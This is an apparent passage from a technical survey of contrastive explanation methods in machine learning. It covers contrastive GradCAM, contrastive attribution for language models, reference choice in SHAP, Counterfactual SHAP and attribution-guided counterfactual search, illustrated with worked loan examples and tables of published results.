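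The experiments used GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the activations of a late layer and their average gradients. Wang and Wang removed its last step, which normally sets negative values to zero. For one photograph, the network gave a probability of 0.73 to the northern fulmar and 0.22 to the black-footed albatross. When Wang and Wang blurred the regions with negative values on the albatross's ordinary map, the albatross's probability fell to 0.01, because the two birds share most of their features. When they used the weighted map to choose the regions instead, it rose to 0.84.

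Across a whole dataset of bird images, they considered only the two most probable classes for each image and rescaled the two probabilities to sum to 1. The second class's probability averaged 0.29 before any blurring. Blurring everything except the regions with positive attributions for that class raised the average to 0.41 with ordinary GradCAM and to 0.78 with the weighted version.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and got 0.46 and 0.76. They also found an incorrect equation and a misreported setting in the original paper, and could not reproduce the look of its heatmaps. Their main reservation is that the test measures changes in probability, so a map derived from the probability would be expected to score better.

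The advantage also depends on the second class having a substantial probability. When that probability was below 0.1, keeping the positive regions left the top class at 0.98 with either kind of map. Eriksson and colleagues note that a contrast could still be useful in such cases if the confident prediction is wrong. Other methods needed changes before they could give contrasts. FullGrad takes absolute values, and without that step its maps were entirely negative and needed rescaling. On a vision transformer, a type of network that mixes information from distant parts of the image, most GradCAM maps were nonsense with or without a contrast, though another method gave better results.

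### Why this word rather than that one

A language model chooses each next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The choice has to fit the grammar, tense and meaning of the text, and an ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all three. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution typically gives most weight to the last word, "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". A contrastive attribution highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

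They adapted three methods to the gap d between the model's outputs for the actual token and the foil:

- Gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient of d over the numbers that represent an input token.
- Gradient × input multiplies that gradient by those numbers and adds up the products.
- Erasure measures how much d falls when the input token is blanked out.

The last two are linear, so they give exactly the difference between two ordinary attributions. The gradient norm is not linear, and Yin and Neubig subtract the gradients before taking absolute values, so the result is generally not the difference between two ordinary gradient norms.

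To test the methods against known answers, they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation of "themselves" rather than "herself" should rank "teenagers" highly. They wrote rules to find the deciding word in several types of pair and scored each method by the reciprocal of that word's rank, which is 1 if it comes first and ½ if it comes second. The averages over the 11 types in their tables are as follows.

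| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Random rankings score 0.57 on both models because the sentences are short. Contrastive explanations do better than ordinary ones on average, but most of the margins are small. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient × input does no better than chance, and it does worse than the ordinary version in 8 of the 11 types.

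On GPT-2, the contrastive versions of both gradient methods did better than the ordinary ones in all seven types where the deciding word was on average two or more words back, and worse in all four where it was usually the word just before. In "Craig explored that grocery store", the word "that" is the evidence for "store" rather than "stores". In simpler pairs, where such a word comes immediately before the noun, ordinary gradient × input scored 0.98 and the contrastive version 0.60. But some of the ordinary methods' success is probably luck, because a method that tends to favour the last word will score well whenever that word is the answer.

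Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations help people. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given a higher probability. Together they gave 4,000 answers. GPT-2 was right in exactly half of the examples, so a student could not succeed just by picking the correct word.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
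|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrast raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which was borderline significant (p = 0.050). For erasure, it raised the share of explanations that students called useful by 18 points, so people evidently felt much more helped than they were.

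A further experiment compared the explanations for thousands of different foils. Foils with similar explanations were related in grammar or meaning. For example, when the actual word was "he", female pronouns and possessives formed one group. The choice of foil therefore largely determines which aspect of the prediction the explanation covers.

### Tracing the errors of large language models

Those tests used short sentences and a foil that the dataset supplied. Tracing a real error is harder, because someone has to find both the token where the output went wrong and a suitable alternative. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with small Qwen3 models' failures on four benchmarks, which cover instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming. Inputs for the agent tasks averaged about 12,000 tokens.

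For each failure, four other language models proposed which token was the first wrong one, and human annotators checked the result. The foil had to be a token that would have put the model back on a correct path. The wrong token's score also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable under the model. Between 17% and 41% of the failures met these conditions, depending on the benchmark. Most of the others were excluded because no suitable foil could be found, so the method covers only a minority of errors.

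In one case the prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, but the smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against the comma, but it did so only in a larger model. Tan and colleagues found that this neglect of relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

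In most of the usable cases outside mathematics, they considered the heatmap of input tokens enough to show what had gone wrong. A heatmap of the prompt is little help with an error in arithmetic, and many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even after they traced relevance through the network's layers. In one, the model had to continue "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" and chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1.

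These judgements depend on people reading heatmaps. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed only 47% to 71% of the time on whether a case was explained. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of a set of programming cases.

A more objective test masked the highest-ranked input tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. Over 60 failures, this took an average of 1.7 tokens with the paper's version of LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. The test compares different attribution methods, not contrastive and non-contrastive versions of the same method, so it doesn't show how much the foil contributed. It also counts any change away from the wrong token as a success, even if the model doesn't switch to the foil.

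Another check suggests the foil's contribution was modest. When Tan and colleagues tried three other foils in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. They take this as a sign of stability, which is reassuring if the choice of foil is uncertain. But it also means most of the explanation concerned the wrong token itself and would have been much the same with any foil. Their version of LRP also does not make the attributions add up to the score gap, so readers cannot treat them as exact shares of it.

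A contrast between single tokens does not explain the text the model has already written, even with a better foil. In an example from *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), a model has written "Le chien est" and continues with "noir". Much of the attribution goes to the three French words, which is correct if the question is why "noir" came next. But the model wrote those words itself, so the paper calls it a "self-attribution fallacy" to treat this as an answer to a question about the user's prompt. Subtracting the attribution of "blanc" would cancel whatever supports both colours equally, but it would still take "Le chien est" as given. Similarly, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some errors build up over many steps, with no single token at which the output goes wrong, and suggest contrasting whole phrases or reasoning steps instead.

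## Comparing the input with a chosen reference

Subtraction determines which two classes an attribution compares, but every attribution also compares the input with a reference. For the loan applicant, the contrastive scores of −1 for income and 2 for debt compare the application with the average one. Someone who asks why they were not approved is more likely to be thinking of an approved applicant.

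### The average score as a foil

SHAP values add up to the difference between a model's score for the input and its average score, so Kumar and colleagues interpret them as answering the contrastive question of why this input got the score f(x) and not the average. On this reading, every SHAP explanation has the average score as its foil, even if the user didn't choose one.

They object that no real case may have that average. If a lender's model gives half the applicants a score of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is 0.5, which nobody receives. If the foil is the outcome people expected, 0.5 is a poor choice, because nobody who knows how this model behaves would expect it.

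### One reference at a time

Merrick and Taly had already proposed a way to replace the average with real cases. Their single-reference game compares x with one other input, r. Features in the set S keep their values from x, the others take their values from r, and the payoff is the change in score relative to r:

v(S) = f(x on S, r elsewhere) − f(r)

With every feature in S, the payoff is f(x) − f(r), so the Shapley values divide the difference between the scores of two actual inputs. Apart from a constant, KernelSHAP's payoff is the average of these payoffs over the background dataset E. Since the Shapley value is linear, it makes no difference whether one averages the payoffs first or the Shapley values afterwards:

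SHAP value of feature i = average, over all r in E, of i's Shapley value against r

SHAP therefore answers many questions of the form "why f(x) rather than f(r)?" and reports the mean answer. (The result does not extend to the conditional version of SHAP, in which the eligible references change with S.)

The decomposition explains some attributions that otherwise look wrong. Suppose the removals company in Merrick and Taly's example recommends only men who lift well, so that sex and lifting play identical roles in the model. For a man who lifts well, KernelSHAP still gives only 0.05 to sex but 0.45 to lifting. Sex scores low only because most of the references are men too. Each feature gets ½ against the 10% of applicants who are neither male nor good lifters. Lifting gets the full 1 against the 40% who are men but lift badly, since only lifting differs. Both features get 0 against the remaining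 50%, who match him on both. The averages are therefore 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 for sex and 0.1 × ½ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45 for lifting.

In the loan example, the review score minus the approve score is 2D − 2I, and the applicant has I = 0.5, D = 1 and H = 1. Against a reference r, income therefore contributes −2(0.5 − I(r)) and debt contributes 2(1 − D(r)). The table compares the applicant with the average applicant and two people the lender approved.

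| Reference | Its review − approve | Income | Debt | History | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average applicant (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| approved, I = 1.5, same D and H | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| approved, D = 0.2, same I and H | −0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

When the reference is the approved person with the higher income, who has the same figures as the neighbour in the earlier example, income is the whole reason for the different outcome. When it is the person with less debt, debt is the whole reason. All three rows are correct, and they describe the same applicant, model, fact and foil.

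This gives whoever picks the reference considerable power over the explanation. A lender that wanted to hide how it treats debt could compare every applicant with richer people who owe just as much, which would keep debt out of the explanations. *We need to explain our explanations* argues that different Shapley games answer different questions about the same person and model, and proposes telling the recipient of an explanation which design choices went into it. A loan applicant who is told that their income was too low, for example, should also be told which approved customer they were compared with.

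### Averages over many references

Averaging attributions over references can hide how much a feature matters in individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly explain a model's prediction that customers would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. Over the whole dataset, the hour of the day has a mean attribution of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the hour has the largest attribution in absolute value in more than 60% of the single-reference games. Its attributions are positive against some references and negative against others, so they nearly cancel in the mean.

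The mean is also uncertain if it comes from a sample. With N references, its 95% confidence interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √N. In the bicycle example, 100 random references gave the hour an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so the sign was unknown. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. However, the official KernelSHAP software shows a warning if the user supplies more than 100 references, because of the computing time.

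Merrick and Taly conclude that the user should choose references to fit a contrastive question. For example, if grading software gives an essay a B+, it is more useful to compare that essay with those that got an A−, the next grade up, than with all essays. They tried this on a model that predicts whether people who borrow through the online lender Lending Club will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, too high for a lender that accepts only 15% of applications.

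| References | Their average score | Recent accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The number of recently opened accounts ranks first either way, but three features that seemed irrelevant also contributed to the refusal. The change is modest because each of the three contributed much less than the main reason.

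Another option is to group the references by the attributions they produce. In one example, a model gave a well-educated person a surprisingly low probability of earning over $50,000. Of the references, 55% also had low predictions and produced attributions close to zero, so they were irrelevant comparisons that diluted the average. Another 4%, with an average prediction of 0.99, produced an attribution of −0.70 for capital gains, but averaging over all references shrank it to −0.03.

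Even with a well-chosen reference, attributions are not advice about what to change. Kumar and colleagues point out that a feature's Shapley value combines several marginal contributions, and the effect of changing only that feature from its value in x to its value in r is just one of them. In the removals example, sex and lifting each get ½ when the reference is an applicant who is neither male nor a good lifter, but changing either feature alone would lower the score by 1.

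### Counterfactual SHAP

Even a background dataset of accepted applicants contains many people who are nothing like the person asking. Albini and colleagues give the example of a customer with new accounts and no mortgage, who learns little from a comparison with home-owners whose accounts are much older. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, selects new references for each applicant:

1. Find the 100 training cases closest to x that received the other decision. Distance here means the sum of the differences in percentile rank over all features, which puts income and debt on the same scale.
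2. Compute SHAP values for x with those 100 cases as the background dataset.
3. For each feature, subtract its value in x from its mean over the 100 cases and keep only the sign. A plus tells the user to increase the feature and a minus to reduce it.

The third step is necessary because a Shapley value measures how much a feature matters, but not which way to move it. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one input, x, and the score 2 − (x − 1)². If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the feature has a Shapley value of 2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, but they might think a further increase would help because the Shapley value is positive and their input is already above average.

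The loan example shows the whole procedure if the two approved people in the earlier table stand in for the 100 neighbours. Averaging their two rows gives attributions of 1 for income, 0.8 for debt and 0 for history. The neighbours' mean income is 1, above the applicant's 0.5, so income gets a plus. Their mean debt is 0.6, below the applicant's 1, so debt gets a minus. The explanation is that income and debt both counted against the applicant, income slightly more, and that the remedy is to earn more and owe less. Income had looked like a strength when the reference was the average applicant.

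The applicant's score is only 1 above the decision threshold, but the attributions add up to 1.8 because the neighbours lie some way past the threshold. Albini and colleagues also tried moving each neighbour in a straight line towards x until it reached the decision boundary. The average score of the references then came within 0.09 of the threshold on all three of their datasets, so the attributions added up to nearly the change in score that the applicant needed.

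Choosing references in this way complicates contrastive attribution. Subtracting one attribution from another requires both to use the same background dataset, but the nearest counterfactuals depend on the model and the decision being explained. One therefore has to choose the references first and then compute a single explanation of the score gap.

### Testing whether the scores point the right way

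Albini and colleagues needed a way to judge whether one attribution is a better guide to action than another. Their measure, counterfactual-ability, imagines a user who follows the explanation in a straight line until the decision changes. The lower the cost of getting there, the higher the counterfactual-ability. It depends on several assumptions about this user:

- The user moves each feature in the direction that the sign suggests.
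- They change only features with positive Shapley values, which counted towards the bad decision.
- They change at most the k features with the highest values, because regulations often require a lender to name only the most important reasons.
- The cost of a change is the number of percentiles that the feature moves through.
- They divide their effort among the chosen features either in proportion to the Shapley values or at random.

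The random version allows for different people finding different changes difficult, and for lenders listing the main reasons without giving numbers.

In the loan example, with raw units instead of percentiles, the explanation against the average applicant has only one positive score, for debt, so the user cuts debt by just over 0.5 and is approved. The explanation against the two approved neighbours gives income a score of 1 and debt a score of 0.8, so a user who divides effort proportionally raises income by about 0.28 and cuts debt by about 0.22. The changes total about 0.5 in both cases, but the straight-line distance is shorter in the second, at 0.36 compared with 0.5. Which explanation is better can therefore depend on how the changes are combined. Albini and colleagues used both measures and report that their results hold for either.

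They trained XGBoost models (ensembles of decision trees) on two lending datasets, HELOC (home equity credit lines) and Lending Club, and one of wine quality ratings. For up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset, they compared Counterfactual SHAP with ordinary SHAP under several background datasets. The strongest competitor used training cases with the opposite decision as its background, regardless of how close they were to the rejected case. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change than this competitor, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

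| Features the user may change | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

Counterfactual SHAP performs better when the user may change two or more features. For a user who acts only on the top reason, it is slightly worse on HELOC and clearly worse on Lending Club. The figures count wins and losses, so they don't measure how much effort a user would save.

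The number of neighbours matters a great deal, and the best number was between 10 and 100, depending on the dataset. With only one neighbour, the result fell to −28.0 on Lending Club for a user who changes one feature, and to −31.7 on HELOC for a user who changes five. Albini and colleagues suggest that so few points describe the decision boundary poorly. With 1,000 neighbours, the result on Wine Quality fell as low as −37.0. This is unsurprising because the training set has only 3,428 wines, so the thousandth neighbour can hardly be close.

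The test has two limitations. First, ordinary SHAP doesn't indicate which way to change a feature, so Albini and colleagues assigned each feature one direction for the whole dataset, based on its correlation with the outcome. Counterfactual SHAP used directions tailored to each case, and some of its advantage may come from these directions rather than from the Shapley values. Second, the users were simulated. The results depend on assumptions about how people act on explanations, and Albini and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may be very different.

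### What the scores add to the counterfactuals

Counterfactual SHAP condenses a set of counterfactuals into one number and one direction per feature. A lender could instead show the applicant the counterfactuals themselves. Albini and colleagues argue that a single counterfactual is clear but leaves the applicant no choice, since it may suggest a change that this person cannot make. A varied set offers a choice, but each counterfactual is a complete application, and few applicants would want to read 100 of them.

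A simpler summary would count how often each feature differs between the applicant and the counterfactuals, as some earlier methods do. But the count can be high for a feature that the model ignores, merely because it tends to change together with one that the model uses. In Counterfactual SHAP such a feature always gets 0, because changing it never alters the score. (Under certain conditions, the two kinds of summary are nevertheless equivalent.)

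Attributions can also show which changes in a counterfactual are unnecessary. Methods that search for counterfactuals often change more features than the new decision requires. In *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, You, Bian and Cao (2024) pair a group of rejected cases with a group of counterfactuals to minimize the total squared distance between partners, and compute Shapley values for each case against its partners. They then make only the most important changes. Across four datasets, twelve models and five search methods, 26% to 45% of the original changes were enough for the same effect.

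Even with one agreed counterfactual, it can be unclear how to divide an effect among features when it depends on several of them changing together. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) describe a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history, whose score improves by more when both change than the sum of the two separate improvements. The Shapley value splits this extra amount equally between the two features. Belahcen and Mussard object that an equal split ignores how the effect builds up between the two endpoints, and that a feature may deserve more credit if it makes the joint effect possible early on.

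Their alternative cuts each feature's change into m steps and treats every step as a player. A feature's share of the joint effect is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the Shapley value and integrated gradients give different results. With m = 1, the new method gives the Shapley value, ½ for each variable. With m = 2, x₁ moves from 0 to 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1.5 to 3. Averaging over all orders of the four steps gives x₁ a share of ⅔. As m grows, the share approaches 1, the result of integrated gradients.

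On a German credit dataset, the finer division changed the ranking of the features in 12.3% of cases, so an equal split usually gives the same order. In a heart disease dataset, Belahcen and Mussard found that cholesterol had a positive contribution under the equal split but a negative one under their finer division. Whether this corrects an error depends on whether the intermediate steps are meaningful. An income can rise gradually, but an applicant either has a checking account or does not. For features like the checking account, they use a weighted average of the model's outputs at the two endpoints. If every feature in a joint effect is handled this way, the split becomes equal again, so the finer division matters only when at least one feature has real intermediate values.

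### Hybrids of two cases

Shapley values against a reference also depend on the model's scores for inputs that mix the two cases. If x and r differ in n features, there are 2ⁿ ways to combine their values, only two of which are the original cases. Suppose x is a 22-year-old with one year of credit history and r is a 60-year-old with 35 years. One of the mixed inputs is a 22-year-old with 35 years of credit history. No such person exists, but the model's score for this input affects the attributions of both age and credit history.

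As with the mismatched product feature described earlier, the model can only extrapolate. Kumar and colleagues describe how Dylan Slack and others exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate illegally on real cases but behave differently on the hybrids that KernelSHAP creates. The explanations make these models look fair, so an auditor who relied on them would clear a discriminatory model.

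Close references reduce the problem. The loan applicant and the approved person with the higher income differ in only one feature, so there are no hybrids between them. If the 22-year-old's references are all in their twenties, swapping ages with them produces nothing strange. This is another argument for using neighbours, as Counterfactual SHAP does. Albini and colleagues chose neighbours partly because training cases are realistic by definition, but a mixture of two realistic cases can still be unrealistic.

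Integrated gradients has a similar weakness, even though it changes all features together. It uses the model's gradients at points on the straight line between the reference and the input, and those points can be unrealistic inputs. For example, if the reference and the input are X-rays of two different patients, the midpoint shows two overlapping sets of ribs.

### Generated images as references

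Pasting parts of one photograph into another gives especially poor hybrids. In *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models*, Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues (2022) avoid this by generating a complete new image for each combination. They explain a classifier that rates the attractiveness of faces. The players in their game are five attributes, such as baldness and youth, rather than thousands of pixels. To find the payoff for a set of attributes, they use an image generator to produce a version of the face in which only those attributes change.

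One face scored 0.73 and its counterfactual scored 0.12. Looking balder contributed −0.34 to the difference, looking older −0.28, having less blond hair −0.03 and wearing less make-up −0.02, while looking more masculine contributed +0.07. The generator may also alter related attributes that it should leave unchanged, a problem that Lahiri and colleagues hope to solve with causal models. They present only four such faces and no systematic test.

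The case for replacing the usual references is stronger for medical images. Integrated gradients often uses a black image as its reference, on the assumption that black means nothing is there. But some diseases show up as an absence. A swallowing disorder may appear as missing pressure in manometry, a recording of pressure along the oesophagus, and a collapsed lung leaves a dark area on a chest X-ray. Where the diseased region is black, it matches the reference, so integrated gradients gives it an attribution of 0.

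Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, instead use a counterfactual, an artificial image of how the same patient would look without the disease. A perfect counterfactual would differ from the original only in the diseased region, so all other pixels would get an attribution of 0. For imperfect counterfactuals, they prove that the error in the attributions is at most proportional to the distance from the perfect one, assuming that the gradients are bounded and change smoothly. A closer reference therefore has a lower worst-case error, though its actual error on a particular image could still be higher.

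The counterfactuals came from two kinds of model, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, while a diffusion model adds noise to an image and then removes it. The table shows the share of total attribution that fell outside the region medical annotators had marked as diseased, so lower values are better.

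| Explanation | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| black reference | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| blurred copy of the input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| average over 50 healthy patients | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| counterfactual, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| counterfactual, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| autoencoder counterfactual minus input, no gradients | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

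The counterfactual references do best on all three datasets. Their advantage over healthy patients suggests that a healthy version of the same person is a better reference than healthy strangers. The last row, which is the plain difference between the input and the counterfactual, helps show what scores add. The plain difference includes every small flaw in the generated image, while integrated gradients gives little weight to differences that the classifier ignores. On manometry, however, the plain difference did slightly better on another measure of overlap with the marked region, at 0.33 compared with 0.32.

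The improvements are moderate in absolute terms. Even the best reference leaves 60% to 85% of the attribution outside the marked region, and on chest X-rays, where the generated images were often poor, the gain over a blurred copy was only two percentage points. The marked region also shows where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the classifier used. Suppose a classifier relies partly on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A counterfactual for the same patient would normally keep the label, so the label's attribution would be exactly 0. That is correct for explaining why the classifier's outputs for the two images differ, since both images have the label. But a developer checking whether the classifier uses the label needs a reference without it.

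## Finding the smallest input change with the help of attributions

The applicant's second question was what would have to change for the lender to approve the application. A counterfactual gives new feature values, while an attribution, even with well-chosen references, gives at most a ranking of the features and a direction for each. Finding the new values requires a search, and there are usually far too many possible inputs to try them all, so several methods use attributions to decide which features to change first.

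### Three meanings of "smallest"

The standard definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is a person who learns that the lender refused a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. To find such statements, they look for a changed input x′ that gets a desired score y′ and stays close to the original x:

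minimise over x′: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target score, the second is the distance from the original input, and λ sets the balance between them. The procedure solves the problem with increasing values of λ until the score is close enough to y′. For the loan applicant, f could be the approve score minus the review score, with a target just above 0. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

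The distance function d determines which inputs count as close. One example is a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. One student's predicted grade is 0.17 above average, and the task is to find the closest input for which the prediction is exactly average.

| Distance | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
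| (original values) | 3.1 | 39.0 |
| squared changes in raw units | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| squared changes, adjusted for each feature's standard deviation | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| absolute changes, divided by each feature's typical deviation from its median | 3.1 | 34.0 |

In raw units, a change of one grade point counts as much as a change of one exam point, although exam scores vary far more, so the search changes the GPA drastically. For another student, it produced a GPA of −1.6. Adjusting for the spread of each feature fixes this. Wachter and colleagues recommend the distance in the last row because it tends to leave most features unchanged. A squared distance favours several small changes over one large change, whereas a sum of absolute changes favours whichever feature has the most effect per unit of distance.

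A counterfactual can be the smallest in at least three senses. It can have the shortest distance from the original, it can change the fewest features, or it can contain no change that one could undo without losing the new decision. The third property is often called irreducibility. In the loan example, the approve score exceeds the review score as soon as income exceeds debt, so with I = 0.5 and D = 1 the applicant has to close a gap of 0.5. (The table leaves out the tiny extra amount that breaks a tie.)

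| Change that leads to approval | Features changed | Straight-line distance | Change that one could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt −0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | none |
| income +0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | none |
| income +0.25, debt −0.25 | 2 | 0.35 | none |
| income +0.3, debt −0.3 | 2 | 0.42 | none |
| debt −1 | 1 | 1.00 | none |
| debt −1, history −1 | 2 | 1.41 | history |

The change in the third row has the smallest straight-line distance, but it alters two features when altering one would be enough. The fifth row alters only one feature, but by twice as much as necessary. The fourth is irreducible because a change of 0.3 in either feature alone is too small, though it is neither the shortest change nor the sparsest. If distance is the sum of absolute changes, the first three rows tie at 0.5.

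Methods differ in which sense of "smallest" they aim for. *PACE* (2026), for example, describes a search for the fewest feature changes, which tries single features before larger combinations. None of the attribution-guided searches below guarantees a smallest counterfactual for every kind of model, and methods that do are much slower.

### Removing features in order of score

The most direct way to use an attribution is to remove the highest-scoring features one by one until the decision changes. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* on data with thousands of yes-or-no features, such as the films a person has watched or the words in a document. In their running example, a model predicts from Sam's viewing history that Sam is male. The counterfactual is a set of films ("Die Hard", "Taxi Driver" and "Mission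 Impossible") whose removal changes the prediction. Removing a film means setting its feature to 0, as if Sam had never watched it.

One could try each film alone, then every pair, and so on. For one user with 34 films, this took 117 minutes because the smallest explanation contained six films, and there are 1.3 million ways to choose six films out of 34. With 151 films, the program ran out of memory after the fourth round.

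An older method, SEDC, avoids most of this work with a best-first search:

1. Remove each feature on its own and record the new score.
2. If no removal changes the decision, keep the one that moved the score furthest towards the other class.
3. Try adding each remaining feature to that set, and again continue with the most promising set found so far.
4. Stop at the first set that changes the decision, or after 50 rounds.

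Ramon and colleagues compared SEDC with two new methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C. These compute a LIME or SHAP attribution once, from 5,000 altered copies of the input, and rank the features by score. They remove the top feature, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until the decision changes. All three methods stop if changing the decision would require removing more than 30 features.

The test covered 13 datasets, each with a linear and a nonlinear model. "Explained" in the table means the method found a counterfactual within the limits.

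| | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained, linear models | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Explained, nonlinear models | 88.5% | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| Median time, lowest to highest dataset | 0.01–0.39 s | 0.34–3.12 s | 0.02–3.65 s |
| Longest time | 212 s | 9 s | 9 s |

With linear models, SEDC always finds the smallest set of features if it finishes. The attribution methods nearly match it, with the same median explanation size on every dataset. This is expected because each feature contributes a fixed amount to a linear score, so removing the largest contributions first is the best strategy.

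With nonlinear models, neither approach is always better. On data about Facebook likes, SEDC explained only 70% of cases, compared with 93% for LIME-C and 90% for SHAP-C. In the cases that all three explained, SEDC's explanations were also longer, with a mean of 8.3 features compared with 3.6 for LIME-C and 4.1 for SHAP-C. On the Libimseti dataset, however, SEDC's explanations were shorter, with a median of 2 features compared with about 4 for LIME-C and 5 for SHAP-C.

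SEDC's failures occur in nonlinear models where removing any one feature leaves the score unchanged. The first step then gives no guidance, and the search continues with a random feature. Suppose the model predicts "male" if someone has watched either of two particular films, and Sam has watched both. Removing one film doesn't change the score. But the Shapley value averages over many subsets, including those where the other film is absent, and gives each film ½. SHAP-C would therefore rank these two films first and find the answer at the second step.

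The attribution methods have their own weaknesses. They compute the ranking once and don't update it as they remove features, whereas SEDC checks the model again at every step. They also depend on a good estimate of the scores. On a fraud dataset with very few positive cases, SHAP-C found no explanation for people with more than 12 active features, because the estimated scores of all their features were 0. Raising the number of altered copies from 5,000 to 7,000 solved the problem.

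Ramon and colleagues prefer LIME-C overall because its speed and success rate vary least. They also suggest using an attribution to set the order in which a search like SEDC tries the features. The choice of method hardly matters on datasets where people have only two or three active features, because even removing features at random gave equally small explanations there.

### Removal in the loan example

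This approach suits film data because each feature has only two values, so the only possible change to a film in the input is to remove it. Income and debt can take any value, so the natural way to remove one is to reset it to the reference, here the average applicant, whose values are all 0.

The attribution of review minus approve is 2 for debt, 0 for history and −1 for income. The search therefore starts with debt and resets it from 1 to 0. That is enough for approval, so the search stops. The resulting cut in debt is 1, twice the necessary amount. The search cannot find the smaller cut because it only tries two values of each feature, the applicant's own and the average.

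It also never raises income. Income is last in the order, and resetting it would lower it from 0.5 to 0, which makes approval harder. The applicant's above-average income already counts in favour of approval, but raising it further by just over 0.5 would be enough for approval.

An ordinary attribution of the review score gives worse results. History then has the highest attribution score, 2, so the search resets it first, and the decision becomes rejection. SHAP-C, which was designed for two classes, would stop here because the decision has changed. A search that continues until approval would also reset debt and succeed. But its result, shown in the last row of the earlier table, combines less debt with an unnecessary change to a worse account history. Using the contrastive attribution avoids this error, but the search still overshoots and misses the option of a higher income.

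### Copying values from other cases

Real cases offer more values to try than a single average. Rathi's search for counterfactuals, the second half of the method that produced the two lists, works as follows:

1. Compute the SHAP values for the desired class Q and select every feature with a negative value.
2. Take the 50 training cases nearest to the input.
3. For each of them, make a copy of the input and replace all the selected features with that case's values.
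4. Keep the copies that the model assigns to Q. If there are none, take 100 neighbours, then 150, and so on.

For the iris flower of species 0, only petal length varies in the results. The original petal length is 1.4 cm, and the shortest that leads to species 1 is 3.0 cm. The printed list continues up to 4.0 cm. Oddly, it begins with the unchanged original flower. A neighbour with the same petal length would produce this copy, but the last step should have removed it because the model had assigned the flower to species 0.

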